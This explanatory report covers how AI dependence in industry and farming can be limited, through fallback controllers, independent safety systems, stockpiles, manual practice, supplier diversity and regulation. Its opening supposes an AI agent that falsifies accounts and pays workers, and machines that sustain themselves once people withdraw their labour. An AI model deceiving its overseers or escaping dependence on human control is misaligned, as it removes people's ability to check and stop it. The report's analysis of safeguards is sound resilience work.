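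An agent that still needs human labour could falsify its accounts and leave people at work. Electricians can keep a plant running without knowing whether its profit figures are true, and an agent with access to money could pay them. The need for human labour protects people less from an agent that deceives them than from one that would do without them. Workers who discover the deception still have some power, because they can refuse to carry out repairs.

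Automating industry gradually removes this limit. A population of machines can sustain itself only if it builds replacements at least as fast as the old machines wear out. A thousand robots that last eight years lose about 125 a year. Their number shrinks if they build only 100 a year, but if they build 200, it grows by 7.5 percent a year and doubles in a little under ten years. Building includes every step, from mining the ore to making the motors and chips. If people still have to make even one essential part, they could stop the whole system, because the robots can build no more robots once the stock of that part runs out.

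In the production web, the limit disappears once robots can build almost anything from raw materials and software can improve itself. Real industry is far from that point, because most industrial robots probably still repeat fixed routines and repairs remain especially hard to automate.

Producers have good reason to want repair robots. A farmer whose combine breaks down in harvest week would buy a machine that could replace a rusted bearing at midnight, and her purchase alone would not change who controls production. But if such machines spread to power stations, mines and chip factories, AI systems could keep running after people withdrew their labour.

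## How producers and governments can keep the ability to do without AI

Producers can keep the ability to work without AI, but they have to pay for equipment, stocks and practice they may not need for years. Measures that protect workers from injury are not enough to keep this ability, because they often work by stopping production, so a plant can be very safe for its staff and still depend heavily on its AI.

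Both problems come up in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, published this guidance with eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.

### One fault in one plant

Suppose an AI program at a chemical plant controls a reactor's feed and its coolant valve. The reactor should stay at 80°C, and above 110°C the reaction runs out of control. One night the supplier installs an update that makes the program underestimate how much heat the reaction produces, so the program starts closing the coolant valve.

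| Time | Reactor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 80°C | The AI tries to close the valve to 10 percent, but a fixed limit holds it at 25 percent |
| 02:05 | 85°C | A monitoring program disconnects the AI, and a simple controller tries to open the valve fully |
| 02:15 | 95°C | The valve has jammed, so the safety system cuts the feed and opens a second coolant line |
| Days 1 and 2 | Cold | Customers receive product from the storage tank |
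| Day 3 | 80°C | With the valve repaired, the simple controller holds the temperature and operators set the feed by hand |
| Day 10 | 80°C | The supplier's corrected program takes over |

The fixed limit acts first because it applies to every instruction the AI sends. It is ordinary code, separate from the AI, that replaces any value outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted one. In this plant it slows the heating from 3°C a minute to 1°C, so the reactor takes 15 minutes instead of five to reach 95°C. Limits cost little to run, but tight ones rule out some of the unusual settings that make AI worth having. Limits can also miss a bad combination, such as feed at its permitted maximum and coolant at its permitted minimum, which together overheat the reactor. Engineers can write rules for combinations too, though in Google's cooling trials some rules together left no permitted action.

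CISA asks owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems. For example, a simple controller could take over from the AI at 85°C. CISA also asks owners to make sure every process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. It warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a good reason to make the switch automatic.

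Most plants already have a simple controller, so the main work is keeping it tuned as the plant changes. The controller can't help if it needs the part that has failed, such as a jammed valve, or if the process was too difficult for it to begin with. In Yokkaichi, conventional controllers could not manage the two valves that AI now runs, so the fallback there is an operator who can still adjust them. The best evidence for simple fallbacks comes from the solar storm of May 2024, when farmers with row markers kept planting without satellite guidance. Their accounts show that the markers worked, but not how much of the crop they saved.

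The safety system acts last and works without the AI. It has its own temperature sensor and valves, and one fixed rule, which is to cut the feed and open the second coolant line at 95°C. The AI has no connection that would let it change that rule. In CISA's view, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. The plant has to buy and test duplicate equipment for a separate system, and false alarms will sometimes stop production.

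The safety system gives less protection if it is not fully separate from the AI and the simple controller. Suppose the AI and the controller together let the reactor overheat once in ten years, and the safety system fails to act one time in a hundred. If these failures are unrelated, the reaction runs out of control once in 1,000 years. If one overheating in 50 has a cause that also disables the safety system, such as a power fault, the reaction runs out of control about once in 340 years.

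### Production while the AI is off

After the shutdown, the reactor is cold and the plant produces nothing for two days. Customers still take 100 tonnes a day from a tank that holds 400, so 200 tonnes are left when production resumes. The operators then make 80 tonnes a day without AI, so the stock shrinks by 20 tonnes a day and lasts until the end of day 12. If nobody could run the plant without AI, the tank would be empty after four days. Without the tank, customers would get nothing for two days and four-fifths of their orders after that.

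At $1,000 a tonne and 8 percent interest, keeping 400 tonnes in stock costs $32,000 a year, plus the cost of the tank. Milk and lettuce spoil too quickly to stockpile. A farm can't store sown fields, so its equivalent of a stock is spare planting capacity.

The operators can run the plant on day 3 only if they have practised without the AI. Suppose the plant switches the AI off one day a month, and each of those days costs $500 in extra steam. The total is $6,000 a year. With 12-hour shifts and four crews, each crew gets six practice shifts a year. Practice can also cause accidents, and managers will want to cancel it when orders are high.

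CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. It also argues that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training. That is doubtful if they only approve the AI's settings, since Bainbridge argued that operators lose their manual skills when they only monitor. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked after a period with AI. They didn't test whether regular practice without it helped, so they don't indicate how many practice days a plant needs.

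Machines that work offline carry their own model, maps and work plan, and can start without authorisation from a server. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product can run on site or without constant internet access. In the Dutch greenhouse trial, the deep_greens team might have saved much of its cucumber harvest with a program that kept watering when the connection failed. On-board computing costs more, and suppliers take longer to learn of faults and correct them. An offline tractor will also repeat any mistake in the model it carries, and it still needs a satellite signal unless it has another way to find its position.

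A producer with a second AI supplier can switch if the first one fails or raises its price. To do so, it has to connect both suppliers' programs to its equipment and keep its records in a form that both can read. FAO warns that technology companies that retain farm data could create data monopolies. If one company holds a farm's field records, the farm can't switch quickly, even if ten others offer the same service.

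Using two suppliers gives little protection if both rent the same underlying model. CISA recommends asking each vendor where its AI models run and requesting a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. A buyer could compare two vendors' lists to see whether they rely on the same components.

Under a right to repair, owners and independent mechanics can get the manuals, parts and diagnostic software they need to fix a machine without its manufacturer. This matters most when a fault hits many farms and the dealers are busy. Manufacturers lose repair income and may charge more for the machine. A careless repair could also disable a safety limit.

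The right to repair helps less with AI than with a gearbox, because a mechanic can replace a camera but can't retrain the model that interprets its pictures. The owner would need an older version of the model to reinstall, or a switch that turns the AI off and leaves the machine usable. CISA suggests that the contract specify when the operator can disable AI features.

Manufacturers may prefer machines that owners rarely need to maintain. FarmingUK quotes a marketing manager at the tractor maker Fendt who wants machines to be "simple and able to look after themselves". Such machines would be easier to adopt, but owners who never have to maintain their tractors will know less about them when they break.

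Fallbacks can also fail together with the system they replace. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it. On a smaller scale, a plant that stores its instructions for manual operation only on its network can't reach them when the network goes down.

### Why producers buy too little fallback

Suppose a farm has a 5 percent chance each year of an AI outage during sowing, and an old tractor would save it $15,000 when that happens. On average the tractor is worth $750 a year (0.05 × 15,000). It costs $1,000 a year to keep, so the farmer sells it. If the tractor would also save other people $10,000 in an outage, for example through lower food prices and steadier work at the local mill, its full value is $1,250 a year (0.05 × 25,000). By selling it, the farmer gains $250 a year on average, but she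 and the others together lose $250.

The farmer would gain financially from keeping the tractor if the yearly chance of an outage were above 6.7 percent, and everyone together would gain if it were above 4 percent. Nobody can estimate the risk of a new system that precisely, and a few years without an outage can make the risk look lower than it is.

A subsidy of a little over $250 a year would persuade this farmer to keep the tractor, and other people would gain more than they pay as long as it stays below $500. But a government can't easily tell which farmers need persuading. If it pays $300 to each of 1,000 farms, and 400 of them would have kept a tractor anyway, it spends $300,000 a year to preserve 600 tractors. That is $500 per preserved tractor, as much as other people gain from it. Officials would also have to check that the tractors still work.

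A mandate costs the government less, but it also applies to farms that hardly need a fallback. Suppose a spare tractor costs $1,000 a year to keep and would save a farm and everyone else only $12,000 in an outage. If the chance of an outage is 5% a year, the tractor is worth $600 a year, and forcing the farm to keep it wastes $400. The burden is heaviest for small farms, because $1,000 a year is $20 a hectare on a 50-hectare farm and $1 a hectare on a 1,000-hectare farm. FAO notes that larger, richer and better-educated producers may already have more capacity to invest in new technology and learn to use it, so a mandate that ignored farm size could widen the gap between them and other producers.

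A regulator could instead require a result, such as the ability to sow half the land within two weeks without AI, and let each farm choose how to achieve it. But if every farm in a district named the same contractor as its backup, the contractor would be unable to serve most of them in a shared outage, even though each farm had met the requirement on paper.

Insurance replaces a rare large loss with a regular small payment, but it can't restore a missed sowing season. It can also weaken the reason to keep a fallback. A farm with full cover for the $15,000 gains nothing by keeping its old tractor unless the insurer offers a discount. That discount would be at most the $750 the insurer expects to save, which is less than the tractor costs. The insurer has no reason to count the harm to others when setting it. Insurance would do more to reduce dependence if insurers refused to cover farms whose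 fallback failed a yearly test.

A public grain reserve protects the people who eat the food. If an outage cut the harvest by 10 percent, a stock equal to about five weeks' consumption would cover the gap. The same grain can serve in a drought or a war, so a reserve may be cheaper than a spare tractor on every farm. The government has to replace the grain before it spoils and resist selling it when money is short. Farmers may also keep fewer fallbacks of their own if they expect the state to step in. And the reserve will run out if farms still can't sow without AI the following year.

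It seems most economical to require only the largest producers to keep a fallback that works without AI, and to hold a public reserve to cover failures among the small farms left out. The largest producers do the most harm to others when they stop, and they can spread the cost of a fallback over the most output.

### What current rules cover

CISA's guidance comes closest to covering dependence, but it is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure. CISA lists dependence on AI as a risk, but its risk table offers only staff education as a remedy. Elsewhere, it asks that owners' emergency procedures include ways to bypass or replace an AI system. Because each owner applies the advice separately, every plant in an industry could follow it and still rely on the same supplier. CISA also acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary computer systems, not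 industrial equipment.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding, but it deals with health and safety. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that the regulation addresses new risks from AI and autonomous mobile machines, and that machines placed on the EU market before that date fall under the old directive. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), companies asked for a delay because they worried that regulators and manufacturers might interpret some of the new requirements differently.

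The Machinery Regulation, in the text that Certifico reproduces, requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". People do this kind of monitoring badly, a problem that Bainbridge described. But the requirement is meant to reduce the operator's fatigue and stress, not to preserve her ability to run the machine by hand.

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to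 the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Critics see this as a loss for workers. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that strict requirements are necessary because people can be seriously injured or killed when AI that should protect them fails. The change makes little difference to timing, because the AI Act's own duties for products would also have started in August 2028 under the postponed timetable. The new machinery requirements must also reflect those duties, but whether protection becomes weaker depends on what the Commission writes.

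The definition of a safety component matters more for dependence. The omnibus excludes AI used only for performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A crop-planning program would probably fall outside the definition even if a thousand farms couldn't sow without it, because failing to sow doesn't directly injure anyone. Cohen and colleagues propose banning sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, but that would not fill this gap either, since farms can depend just as heavily on simple steering software.

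Technical standards concentrate on injury too. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, in 2025. It covers measures such as guards, speed limits and emergency stops. ISO 18497 applies to driverless farm machines. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, describes the 2018 edition as performance-based. ISO replaced that edition in 2024 with a four-part standard that covers obstacle detection and the zones in which machines may work alone. A tractor that always stops in front of a person could meet such a standard and still leave its owner unable to sow when the software fails.

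California restricts driverless tractors under a 1977 rule (Western Livestock Journal, *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*). The state wanted to prevent rollovers and keep workers from jumping off moving machines (Agri-Pulse, *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*). Self-propelled farm equipment must have an operator at the controls (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The operator may ride elsewhere on the machine only if the controls are within 10 feet and the speed is no more than 2 miles an hour.

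Agri-Pulse reports that a Cal/OSHA memo makes an exception to California's operator requirement, allowing driverless machines if no workers are in the danger zone. In a vineyard near Hopland, six robots treat the vines with ultraviolet light at night, and a person in the field controls them. Cal/OSHA found no equivalent operator requirement in federal rules. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board noted that the state's rules for autonomous vehicles on public roads don't apply to farm equipment on private land.

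The board has rejected two petitions to relax the rule. When Cal/OSHA reviewed the first, from 2019, it found a "dearth of empirical study". Monarch Tractor filed the second in December 2021, and after rejecting it the board told its staff to follow the company's experimental trial. Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on a state advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from Californian farms but that the rule prevents anyone from collecting it. By 31 August 2026, the state had given no formal notice of a new rule.

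California's rule that tractors must have an operator at the controls unintentionally preserves a fallback, because farms keep both drivers and tractors they can steer. But farms must still pay the drivers' full wages, and the drivers still risk a rollover. The state could allow several manufacturers to run supervised trials on farms that keep their drivers and old tractors during the trials. This would produce the missing safety data without relying on one company's survival.
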